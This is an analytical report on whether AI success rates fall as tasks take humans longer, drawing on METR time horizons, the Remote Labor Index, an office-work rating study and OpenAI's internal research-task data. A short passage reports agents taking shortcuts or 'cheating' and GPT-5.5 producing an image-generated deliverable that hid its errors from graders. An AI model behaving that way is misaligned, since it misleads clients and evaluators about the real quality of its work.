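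More long tasks would help, but people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has so far measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Self-contained long tasks are also harder to find. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. The Remote Labor Index avoided paying to time people by buying finished work and using the freelancers' own figures for how long it took.

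METR's time horizons depend on how long each task takes a human, and METR treats those times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, tests how errors in those times affect the horizons. Counting failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were wrong in the same direction on every task, by as much as two people typically differ, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The 16-hour model's horizon could then be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours, and its predicted success rate on a 29-hour project anywhere from 19% to 56%.

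Estimates of the growth rate are much more stable than estimates of the horizon itself. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Kwa and colleagues explain that an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so the trend changes less than any single point on it. This is somewhat reassuring for forecasts of progress, but predicting success on a 29-hour project this year requires the horizon itself.

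### Passing the tests and satisfying a client

METR has tried to correct exaggerated interpretations of its chart. METR's *Notes* page lists a January 2026 note by Thomas Kwa that answers common misinterpretations and explains the measure's limits. According to METR's main page on time horizons, an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day, because METR counts the hours a newcomer would need. Nor would it mean that AI can automate jobs in general, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

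In follow-up work, METR's researchers judged AI results as a whole, the way a colleague would, instead of relying on automatic tests, and METR says that performance dropped substantially. A later study estimated that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. A fix can pass the tests and still be badly organized or break something that no test covers.

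Freelancers' clients judge work as a whole, as do the evaluators in the Remote Labor Index. If half of the successes in the worked prediction were unusable, the predicted automation rate for the index would fall from 56% to 28%. This crude correction, borrowed from software, still leaves the prediction well above 15.8%, but it removes more of the gap than any reasonable change in the slope would.

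### Objections to the measure

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Part of his case rests on differences between METR's tasks and real work that Kwa and colleagues list themselves. Programs score all the tasks, which favors work with one right answer. No task involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. A freelancer who sends a client the wrong file may lose the commission, whereas a METR agent can usually try again.

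Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved over time at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. The similar rate of improvement supports the growth trend, but the worse performance on messy tasks counts against using the curve for freelance projects, which are presumably messier than anything in METR's collection.

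Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people from its own circle. METR says the people it hires are skilled professionals with about five years of experience. The choice of people could well shift every horizon, as the range in ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests. If stronger people had taken on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which would also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and has asked METR for the data.

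Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, published a more basic objection on his newsletter in 2025. *The latest AI scaling graph* praises the care put into the tasks and the technical paper but calls the premise flawed, because METR measures a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and different things are hard for people and computers. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand takes a person a long time and a computer almost none. The post also criticizes METR's publicity for dropping the paper's qualifications, and it criticizes readers who then forecast that AI would soon do most hour-long cognitive tasks.

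Kwa and colleagues found that human time, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI's average success rates within METR's own collection of tasks. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that the link is uneven even there. Marcus's objection is stronger when the curve is applied to work outside software. A 3D animation and a data-processing script may both take a person ten hours, but METR's data don't show that a model would be equally likely to complete both.

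## Does success on freelance projects fall as they get longer?

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 kinds of work and records how long most of its projects took a freelancer, so it can be used to test directly whether longer work is harder for AI outside software. The Center for AI Safety ran this test in 2026 and found that agents did not complete a larger share of shorter projects than of longer ones.

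### The test and its result

The agents available at launch completed too few projects to compare, so the Center had to wait for better models. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, dates the new results to July 2026. Most of the data came from Fable 5, which completed 38 projects, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Some reports give Fable 5's success rate as 16.1% instead of 15.8% because, as The Decoder explains, evaluators could grade only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes, so Fable 5 seems to have completed three of the remaining 22.

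The Center ran the Anthropic models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, each company's own coding agent. It added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing, so agents could use desktop programs such as Blender for 3D work, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. Agents worked with the 24-hour limit, the $50 or $150 budget and the critic agent described earlier, and had a data-center graphics processor when a project needed one.

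The Center grouped the projects by human completion time and compared each model's success rate across the groups. For all three models, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

A time horizon makes little sense when the slope is this shallow. With a slope of −2.0, which is typical of METR's software tasks, an overall success rate of 15.8% would put Fable 5's 50% horizon at about one hour. With a slope of −0.27, roughly what researchers have found for text-based office tasks, the horizon would be about a fortieth of a second, because projects would have to be more than a million times shorter to raise the chance of success from 16% to 50%. If the slope were +0.27, the model would reach 50% only on projects of about 19 million hours. The Center decided not to report a time horizon and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

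METR's own rule would lead to the same decision. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measures how much the odds of failure grow when a task takes people twice as long. If the odds grow by less than a factor of 1.28 for more than half of the models, the paper treats the link between task length and failure as too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful. That cut-off equals a slope of about −0.83 per tenfold increase in length.

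### Quick jobs that fail and long jobs that succeed

The Center attributes this to the many things besides length that determine whether a model succeeds. Models still can't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They can take minutes to finish other work that would take a person hours, including some code and digital art. The Center adds that the pattern may change as models improve.

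The examples are plausible given how the agents work. An agent that sees the screen as a series of screenshots can manage a spreadsheet, which doesn't change while the agent thinks, but a fast game changes before the agent can act. An illustrator spends hours on a picture because drawing by hand is slow, whereas an image generator produces the whole picture at once. Mazeika and colleagues saw a similar pattern at launch, when the few successes were mostly in audio and image work, such as making sound effects for a retro video game or separating vocals from the accompaniment, along with report writing, collecting data from the web and coding interactive charts.

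METR had already found that other measures of size barely predict success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps, because the question stays short and the model still has to find only a few moments. The comparison with freelance work is loose, since a person can skip through an hour-long video without spending an hour on it.

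On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly related to what a job paid. This surprised METR because the skills involved seemed close to those in its own tasks. Price is a rough guide to how long a job takes. In the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues report a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of price and hours. The o1 result therefore suggests that success can be unrelated to a job's length even within one trade, although clients may also pay more for urgency or a rare skill.

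### How much a sample of 240 projects can show

Fable 5's 38 successes are a small sample, and only about 32 of them should have a known length, because freelancers gave times for 84% of projects, or about 202. By the log-normal estimate, about 13 of the 240 projects took more than 100 hours, and about 11 of those should have a recorded time. An agent with a 16% chance of completing each of those 11 would complete about two on average, but would complete none about 15% of the time by chance.

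The table shows how different slopes would appear in this sample. Each row assumes the same overall success rate of 15.8%, and the last two columns cover the shorter and longer halves of the 202 projects, 101 each.

| Slope per tenfold | Success at 3 hours | Success at 40 hours | Successes in shorter half | Successes in longer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16 | 16 |
| −0.27 | 18% | 14% | 18 | 14 |
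| −0.83 | 22% | 10% | 21 | 11 |
| −2.0 | 29% | 4% | 26 | 6 |

Chance typically moves the gap between the two halves by about five successes. With METR's software slope, the gap would be about 20, which would be obvious on the chart. With a slope of −0.27, it would be about four, so a sample this small could easily show no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

Fitting a curve to all the projects uses more of the information than splitting them in half. For a shallow slope, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is approximately:

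standard error = 1 / (s × √(N × p × (1 − p)))

Here N is the number of projects, p is the overall success rate, and s is the spread of the base-10 logarithms of the hours, which is 0.59 in the index. With N = 202 and p = 0.158, the standard error is about 0.33. If the fitted slope for Fable 5 were zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.64 to +0.64. A slope of −0.27 would fall well inside that interval, METR's cut-off of −0.83 slightly outside it, and METR's software slope far outside it.

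Detecting a slope of −0.27 four times out of five would take about 2,300 projects with known times, more than ten times as many as the index has. The slopes for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are less precise than Fable 5's because those models succeeded less often. Their standard errors are about 0.43 and 0.49, respectively. The three slopes are also not independent tests, because all the models attempted the same projects, and a long project that is easy for one model is probably easy for the others.

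The result is therefore strong evidence against a steep fall across the whole collection and weak evidence that there is no fall at all.

### Mixing different trades

Success can also fall with project length within each kind of work but look flat across the whole collection. This could happen if, for example, an index contained only web projects and 3D animations, models were much better at web projects, and web projects tended to be longer.

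| | 5-hour projects | 50-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| Web projects completed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| 3D animations completed | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| All projects completed | 16 of 100 (16%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The agent does worse on longer projects in both trades, but its overall success rate stays at 16% because the long projects include more of the work it does well. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Conversely, if the hardest trades had the longest projects, the overall rate would fall with length even if length made no difference within any trade.

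The Center's examples fit the first of these patterns. Music transcription and playtesting are quick but hard for models, while coding and digital art are long but easy for them. If such cases are common in the index, they would make the line flatter.

Combining trades can flatten the relationship between project length and success, even when every trade has the same range of lengths. Suppose the agent has a 500-hour time horizon in a trade that makes up 17% of projects and always fails at everything else. With a slope of −2.0, it would complete 98% of the 5-hour projects in that trade and 88% of the 50-hour ones. Its success rate across all projects would fall from 16.7% to 15%, a drop far too small to detect with 202 projects. A 500-hour horizon is an extreme assumption for coding, but it may not be for making images.

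Large differences between kinds of work are plausible. In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning problems. Projects in the index require both sorts of skill in varying proportions, so the Center's result is compatible with METR's finding that success falls steeply with length on software tasks. But the number of hours a freelance project took is a poor guide by itself to whether a model could do it.

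Separating the trades would help, but the index averages only about ten projects per category, too few to analyze each one alone, and Fable 5 would succeed on fewer than two of them. Fitting one shared slope while giving each category its own baseline success rate would use the data better, because it would compare long and short projects only within the same kind of work. Categories where the agent fails at everything would still contribute nothing to the estimate.

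### Hours, graders and budgets

Errors in the recorded hours would also make a real slope look flatter. A twenty-hour project that a freelancer remembers as ten hours ends up among the shorter projects, and errors like this in both directions shrink the measured difference between shorter and longer projects. If freelancers' figures are typically wrong by a factor of two, random error accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of hours, and a true slope of −2.0 would appear as about −1.5. Errors of a factor of three would reduce it to about −0.7, close to the smallest slope the Fable 5 sample can detect.

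Errors that large are unlikely to be typical, because reported hours track reported prices closely and prices often record what a client paid. This check is imperfect because a freelancer who had forgotten how long a fixed-price job took might have estimated the hours from the fee. The 16% of projects without a recorded time could shift the result in either direction.

Limited grading time could hide a fall in success on longer projects, because evaluators may pass bad work that they don't have time to check. At launch, evaluators had 20 minutes to grade the bathroom and apartment commission, which is less than a minute per file. Someone who opens only some of the files may miss a wrong measurement in a lighting plan, whereas 20 minutes is enough to check a project of two advertisements thoroughly.

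Agents sometimes make such mistakes harder to spot, as GPT-5.5 did with its image-generated bathroom. Mazeika says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that the team first noticed agents taking shortcuts while working on the Remote Labor Index.

However, evaluators would have to miss a fairly large number of failures to produce a flat line. Suppose Fable 5 really completed 16 of the 101 shorter projects and only 6 of the longer ones. To make the two halves look equal, evaluators would have to wrongly accept about 10 of the 95 failed longer projects and almost none of the failed shorter ones. At launch, the researchers rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, which should have caught most such errors. But deliverables have since improved, and Mazeika and colleagues expected better work to take longer to evaluate and evaluators to agree on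 it less often.

Limits on the agents' spending and time have the opposite effect. Projects that take a person longer often need more files, rendering and rounds of revision, so an agent is more likely to run out of money or time on them. The Center set its budgets so that agents wouldn't reach the cap on too many projects, which implies that they reached it on some. Higher limits would probably help agents more on long projects than on short ones, which might make the line rise more clearly. The Center plans to study the effect of spending more.

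The index leaves out writing projects such as blog posts and advertising copy, many of which AI could already do. These projects are probably shorter than average. If so, leaving them out removed successes among short projects and flattened the line relating success to length.

Long projects in the index may also be easier than other long work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes the index's tasks as well-defined and relatively self-contained. A forty-hour project with a complete brief doesn't require an agent to learn how a company works or to deal with a client who changes the plan halfway through. If long jobs are hard for models because of those demands, the index would show little of that difficulty.

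No single measurement problem seems large enough to hide a decline as steep as the one METR found on software tasks. Together with the mix of trades, though, these problems could easily hide a moderate decline.

### Newer and stronger models

Scores have risen a great deal since July, when the top score was 15.8%. In October 2026, IT Brew reported that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic could do passable work on about a fifth of the projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives figures that Anthropic published on November 9: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score is closer than July's top score to the 56% that a 16-hour time horizon would predict for the whole index.

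These overall rates aren't split by human completion time, so the July test remains the evidence on length. Repeating it with Fable 5.2 would be worthwhile because a 41.3% success rate gives about 99 successes, compared with 38 for Fable 5. The standard error of the slope would fall from 0.33 to about 0.24, and the test would detect a slope of −0.7 about four times out of five. With Fable 5, the slope has to be about −0.9 to be detected that often.

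A steep slope would also be easier to see in Fable 5.2's results. If the model's success rate fell with project length as steeply as METR found for software tasks, then with an overall rate of 41.3% it would complete about 68% of three-hour projects and 18% of forty-hour ones. If length made no difference, it would complete about 41% of projects at every length, including about five of the roughly 13 that took a freelancer more than 100 hours.

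## Does success fall with length across text-based office work?

The freelance results make a steep fall in success with length unlikely, but about 200 projects with known times are too few to reveal a gentle one. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study of office work, did find a gentle fall. It used 60,845 ratings of AI answers from people with experience of the work and found a slope of −0.27, whereas METR's software tasks typically give a slope of around −2.0.

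If the −0.27 figure holds for office work in general, giving a model a forty-hour assignment is only slightly riskier than giving it a four-hour one. How widely it holds depends largely on how the researchers, MIT's FutureTech group, built their tasks.

### From a job description to a test

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks that people in each occupation do. GPT-4 screened the database's 18,786 task descriptions and kept the 62.6% for which it estimated that a text-only language model could cut the time a worker needs by more than 10%. This removes most physical work, but farming and construction jobs are still represented by their planning and paperwork.

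A typical task description is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes", which is too general to test anyone on. GPT-5 therefore wrote specific scenarios of up to about 150 words. In the restaurant scenario, the till has just stopped working and a party of five wants three separate checks. Appetizers are half price before six, the manager has waived the charge for the nachos, and one guest has a gift card. GPT-5 then rejected any scenarios that required a non-text answer or relied on missing information.

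Five models from a pool of 41 answered each scenario in no more than 700 words. The models in the pool were released between June 2023 and August 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are among the newest.

Mertens and colleagues found the graders through Prolific, an online survey platform, and required at least six months of experience in the occupation. Graders first checked whether a scenario was realistic and representative, and got another if it wasn't. Without knowing that AI had written the answers, they scored each one from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the manager could use the answer as it stands, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that. The researchers count 7 or more as success. They threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and other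 signs of carelessness.

Each grader also reported how long the work would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours, the mean was 10.6 hours, and about a tenth of the tasks would take 25 hours or more. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks in 12,078 scenarios.

### A gentle decline

Models gave a usable answer 60% of the time. The fitted curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes of human work)

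The time in the formula has to be in minutes, because the median of 165 minutes then gives 60%, which matches the overall rate, whereas using hours would give 71%. The table applies the same calculation to the three quality levels, each with its own curve.

| Human completion time | Usable without edits | As good as an average worker's, or better | Better than an average worker's |
|---|---|---|---|
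| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 7 hours | 58% | 47% | 26% |
| 29 hours | 54% | 43% | 23% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 40% | 21% |

Starting from 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. A curve with METR's slope of −2.0 and the same 60% success rate at the median task length would fall to 16% at 29 hours and 6% at 100 hours.

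The decline is small but almost certainly real. The slope's standard error is 0.017, about a twentieth of the error on the slope for Fable 5's freelance projects. But a task's length is of very little help in predicting whether a particular answer will pass. The pseudo-R², which measures how much better the curve predicts individual outcomes than the overall average does, is 0.005, where the maximum is 1.

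Part of the decline also comes from the mix of occupations. When Mertens and colleagues compared long and short tasks only within the same occupation, the slope shrank to −0.17. Occupations with longer tasks tend to be those where models do worse at any length, so combining occupations exaggerates the decline. In the freelance data, combining different trades could have hidden a decline instead.

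### Differences between kinds of work

The slope varies a good deal among the study's 22 job families, which are O*NET's groupings of occupations. Success falls detectably with length in eleven families, where slopes range from −0.14 to −0.39. In the other eleven, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table shows seven families, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

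| Job family | Average hours | Usable answers | Slope per tenfold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 2.9 | 65.5% | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 | 55.1% | −0.34 | −0.50 to −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 20.2 | 55.6% | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
| Business and financial operations | 13.7 | 55.6% | −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.2 | 63.9% | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
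| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 3.8 | 64.9% | −0.06 | −0.20 to +0.08 |
| Legal | 10.1 | 49.8% | +0.07 | −0.32 to +0.46 |

A slope that doesn't differ detectably from zero isn't necessarily zero. Legal work has only 600 ratings, and its interval easily includes −0.27. The same is true of the intervals for nine of the eleven families without a detectable slope. Healthcare practitioners are the clearest case of a nearly flat line, because they have more than 5,000 ratings and their whole interval is well above −0.27.

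No family's interval reaches −0.83, the slope at which METR begins to treat a time horizon as meaningful. The slope for computer and mathematical occupations, the closest match to METR's own subject matter, is −0.29. A steep curve therefore probably has more to do with what METR asks models to do and how it checks the results than with the subject of software.

### Newer models and larger models

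The researchers also compared the models by age and by size. Models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on tasks of every length, roughly 8 percentage points on five-minute tasks and 9 points on 100-hour tasks by the fitted curves. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat smaller ones by a margin that shrank with task length, from about 10 points on five-minute tasks to about 5 points on 100-hour tasks. The size groups are somewhat uncertain because several developers don't publish their models' sizes.

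Both patterns hold when the analysis includes age and size together. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine smaller pieces of work, which size alone doesn't provide. This explanation would fit the data, but they haven't tested it.

The paper's title refers to two ways AI could spread through work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, its success rate improves a little on all tasks at once. The parallel gains of newer models look like a rising tide, at least up to August 2025, when the newest models in the study came out.

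### Why doubling times mislead when the curve is flat

Mertens and colleagues also estimate how fast the best models of each period improved. The log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year at every length, and the slope for these models was −0.31. From these they calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months.

That sounds extremely fast, but the number comes mostly from the slope. Raising a curve by some amount has the same effect as moving it to the right, and the distance to the right is the rise divided by the steepness. A rise of 0.411 on a slope of −0.31 moves the curve 1.33 tenfold steps to the right in a year. A doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold step, so:

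doubling time in years = 0.301 × steepness / yearly gain in log-odds

The table keeps the yearly gain at 0.411 and changes only the slope. In every row, if models complete a task 60% of the time this year, they will complete it 69% of the time next year.

| Slope per tenfold | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.9 months |
| −0.31 (best models, office tasks) | 2.7 months |
| −0.83 (METR's cut-off) | 7.3 months |
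| −1.08 | 9.5 months |
| −2.0 (typical of METR's software tasks) | 17.6 months |

The same improvement can therefore look like a doubling every month or every 18 months. If the line were flat, any improvement would make the doubling time zero.

The fitted horizons are also implausible. For a model released in August 2025, the trend gives a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, more than half a working year, and an 80% horizon of about two and a half minutes. METR estimated a 50% horizon of between two and four hours for GPT-5, which was released that month. The 1,300-hour figure is far beyond the longest tasks in the data and comes mostly from extending a nearly flat line until it reaches 50%.

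Comparisons between studies have the same problem. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models released since 2024, almost the same as the 2.7 months for office work. But with a slope of −2.0, a doubling every 89 days requires the log-odds of success to rise by about 2.5 a year, six times the gain on the office tasks. At these rates, a software task that models complete 20% of the time would rise to 75% a year later, while an office task would rise from 20% to 27%. Mertens and colleagues describe their improvement rates as being at the upper end of existing estimates. That is correct for doubling times, but success rates rise far faster on METR's tasks.

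The researchers recognize the problem, so they prefer to report how fast success rates are rising, which is 8 to 10 percentage points a year, with the failure rate halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace continued, models would give usable answers to between 88% and 97% of these tasks by 2030. The researchers regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

### Why METR's curve is steeper

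Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data with their own formula and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as −0.27. The real gap is probably larger, because Kwa and colleagues' curves for single models typically have slopes of around −2.0. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a shallower slope of about −1.4, still steeper than −1.08.

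One likely reason for the difference is that fitting a single curve to many models gives too shallow a slope when the models differ greatly in ability. Suppose one model has a horizon of 1 minute and another a horizon of 100 minutes, both with a slope of −2.0. On one-minute tasks they succeed 50% and 98% of the time, an average of 74%. On 100-minute tasks they succeed 2% and 50% of the time, an average of 26%. A curve through those two averages has a slope of −1.05, about half as steep as each model's own. The models in METR's data differ even more widely than these two.

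Mertens and colleagues checked whether mixing models had also flattened the office curve. With few exceptions, the curves for individual models were no steeper than the combined one, and allowing each model its own baseline success rate left the slope at −0.25. Mixing models therefore doesn't explain why the office curve is so flat. If anything, it makes the difference from METR's curve look smaller, since a fair comparison would be between −0.27 and METR's −2.0.

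#### Very short tasks

METR's data includes tasks that take only a few seconds, while O*NET has none that short. Models nearly always succeed on these tasks, which could make METR's curve steeper. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope barely changed, from −1.08 to −0.99.

An analysis by METR (2026) suggests that short tasks can even have the opposite effect, because models occasionally fail trivial tasks and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. These changes imply that the slope steepened from −1.4 to about −2. METR also found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for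 each, so the shallower slope for Opus 4.6 may be mostly noise.

#### Errors in the reported hours

As with the freelance projects, random errors in the durations could have flattened the line. To see how much error this would take, Mertens and colleagues started with a true slope of −1.08 and added random errors to the durations until the slope shrank to −0.27. Half of the durations had to be off by a factor of more than 5.5, which they consider implausible.

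Their test is too lenient, however, because it adds errors to the reported hours as if those were correct, when they already contain any errors the graders made. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the reported hours have a standard deviation of about 0.66, judging by their 10th and 90th percentiles. To shrink a slope to a quarter of its true size, errors must account for about three quarters of the variance in reported hours. That is a standard deviation of 0.57, or a median error of about a factor of 2.4.

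An error of 2.4 times is much more plausible than one of 5.5. Even METR's researchers, who know their own tasks well, had a median error of about two times when METR compared their estimates with measured times. Errors of that size in the survey would imply a true slope of about −0.5. Survey participants guessing from a 150-word scenario may well do worse.

However, errors in the reported hours could hide a slope of −1.08 only if most of the differences in those hours were meaningless. That is hard to believe when the tasks range from splitting a restaurant check, at five minutes, to designing a management training program, at a week. The errors probably make the measured slope of −0.27 shallower than the true one, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between −0.27 and −1.08.

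Rating errors also make the measured slope shallower. METR's scoring programs give nearly the same result every time, but in the office study one person judged each answer. If those graders were about as inconsistent as GDPval's, who agreed 71% of the time, and if all their disagreement was random error, that alone would shrink a slope by about a third. Correcting for both this and a median twofold error in the hours would put the true slope at roughly −0.8. This is a rough upper estimate of its steepness, and it is still less than half of METR's typical slope.

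#### One right answer or many

Mertens and colleagues think the type of task is a more important explanation. Most of METR's tasks are well defined, such as finding a bug or implementing a known algorithm, and a program checks the result. One mistake anywhere in a long piece of code can make it fail. Office tasks are often open-ended, and a plan for a training session may still be usable if one paragraph is weak. Longer tasks of this kind bring more mistakes, but these don't necessarily get the answer rejected.

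This explanation fits the evidence best, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would have the same models do determinate and open-ended tasks of the same lengths under the same conditions. The two collections also differ in how the models work. METR's agents take many steps with files and tools, while the models in the office study wrote one short answer. The result for computer occupations doesn't separate these possibilities, because those tasks also had short written answers.

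### What a 25-hour task measures when the answer is 700 words

Writing 700 words in 25 hours works out to about one word every two minutes, so in real work most of the time goes into tasks other than writing, such as finding information, talking to colleagues, trying out options and producing the full set of documents. The study removes nearly all of this other work. The scenario supplies the facts, models have no files or tools and can't ask questions, and GPT-5 had instructions to write scenarios that a good answer could cover in three pages.

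For example, in one task that took graders about a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month program for future supervisors at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. The scenario gives the budget, the limit on time away from work and a list of required parts, such as selection criteria, a curriculum outline and a plan for measuring results. It then asks for a description of the design and the approach to evaluation. The week presumably covers developing the program in enough detail for the company to run it, whereas the model only has to write a one- or two-page summary.

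Some answers that count as good leave out things the scenario asked for. In one example, a network administrator has to plan a live session to teach 25 staff to use a new login system, and the scenario asks for a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The answer Mertens and colleagues present as good recommends sharing links to a guide and a quiz but includes neither. The bad answer has headings for both with nothing useful underneath. With either answer, whoever runs the session would still need to write the guide and the quiz.

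Under these conditions, one would expect a roughly flat line even if long work were much harder for AI. The hours refer to the real job, but the ratings are for a short piece of writing about it. Every scenario has about the same number of words and every answer has the same maximum length, so the model does about as much work on a "one-hour" task as on a "25-hour" one.

Mertens and colleagues argue the opposite about the word limit. If long tasks need long answers, they reason, the limit should hurt models most on long tasks and make the line steeper. They add that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit rarely mattered. Their reasoning would be convincing if graders had demanded the complete deliverable. But if graders accepted a summary as a fair response to a request for a summary, the short format made long tasks easier. Models may have stayed under 600 words partly because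 their instructions asked them to be concise and, where possible, shorter than the limit.

Nearly all graders estimated the human hours for a task after reading the five answers, so a tidy one-page solution may have made the task seem quicker than it is. This is a smaller concern, because the slope stayed between −0.26 and −0.27 when the researchers repeated the analysis with different versions of the time question. The order of the answers mattered more. Early graders saw them in a fixed order, and their ratings gave a slope of −0.36. Later graders saw them in random order, which is a better design, and their ratings gave a flatter slope of −0.24.

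The choice of tasks may also favor work that is shorter than it looks. Graders picked a task from a list for their occupation and could turn down scenarios that seemed unrealistic. A long task that doesn't fit into 150 words, such as negotiating with a supplier over several weeks, was less likely to pass GPT-5's screening and the graders' check. The researchers acknowledge that their method leaves out work that depends on opening and editing files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

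Models did better at describing work than at doing it. By the fitted curve, models from 2025, including GPT-5, gave usable answers to about 57% of office tasks that take a person 29 hours. GPT-5 completed four of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the average project also took about 29 hours but clients expected finished drawings, videos or working code.

In GDPval, where models also have to produce the actual document or spreadsheet, win rates did fall steadily as tasks got longer.

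## Does success fall with length in work done inside AI companies?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on tasks selected and prepared for evaluation. AI companies also have records of the everyday tasks their own researchers give to coding agents. In 2026 OpenAI published success rates from such records, grouped by how long each task would take a person, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart. In OpenAI's figures, success falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's software tasks.

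### How a classifier grades the work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. According to the LessWrong discussion of it, OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January 1 to July 31. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. Nobody timed a human doing the same work.

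OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing, for example, the outcome is clear if the run then finishes, but uncertain if the researcher closes the window and never mentions the problem again. If a fifth of tasks had uncertain outcomes and the reported success rate was 35%, the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 48%, depending on how those tasks ended. Long tasks are probably harder to judge, so the uncertainty may well grow with length.

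### Success rates from March to October

OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two lengths of task.

| Human completion time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did worse on the longer tasks in both months. The two length bands have logarithmic midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a factor of two apart. Between them, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, which gives slopes of about −2.3 and −1.5 per tenfold increase in length. The slope is typically about −2.0 for METR's software tasks and was −0.27 in the office study.

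A slope estimated from two neighboring bands is imprecise. If each October rate were off by up to three percentage points, in opposite directions, the slope could be anywhere from −0.7 to −2.4. Even −0.7 is steeper than the estimate for any of the 22 job families in the office study.

Success rates differed more between kinds of work than between one task length and the next. OpenAI found that agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives 72% for technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. A long monitoring task may involve fewer decisions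 than a coding task of the same length, because someone who watches a training run for four hours spends much of that time waiting.

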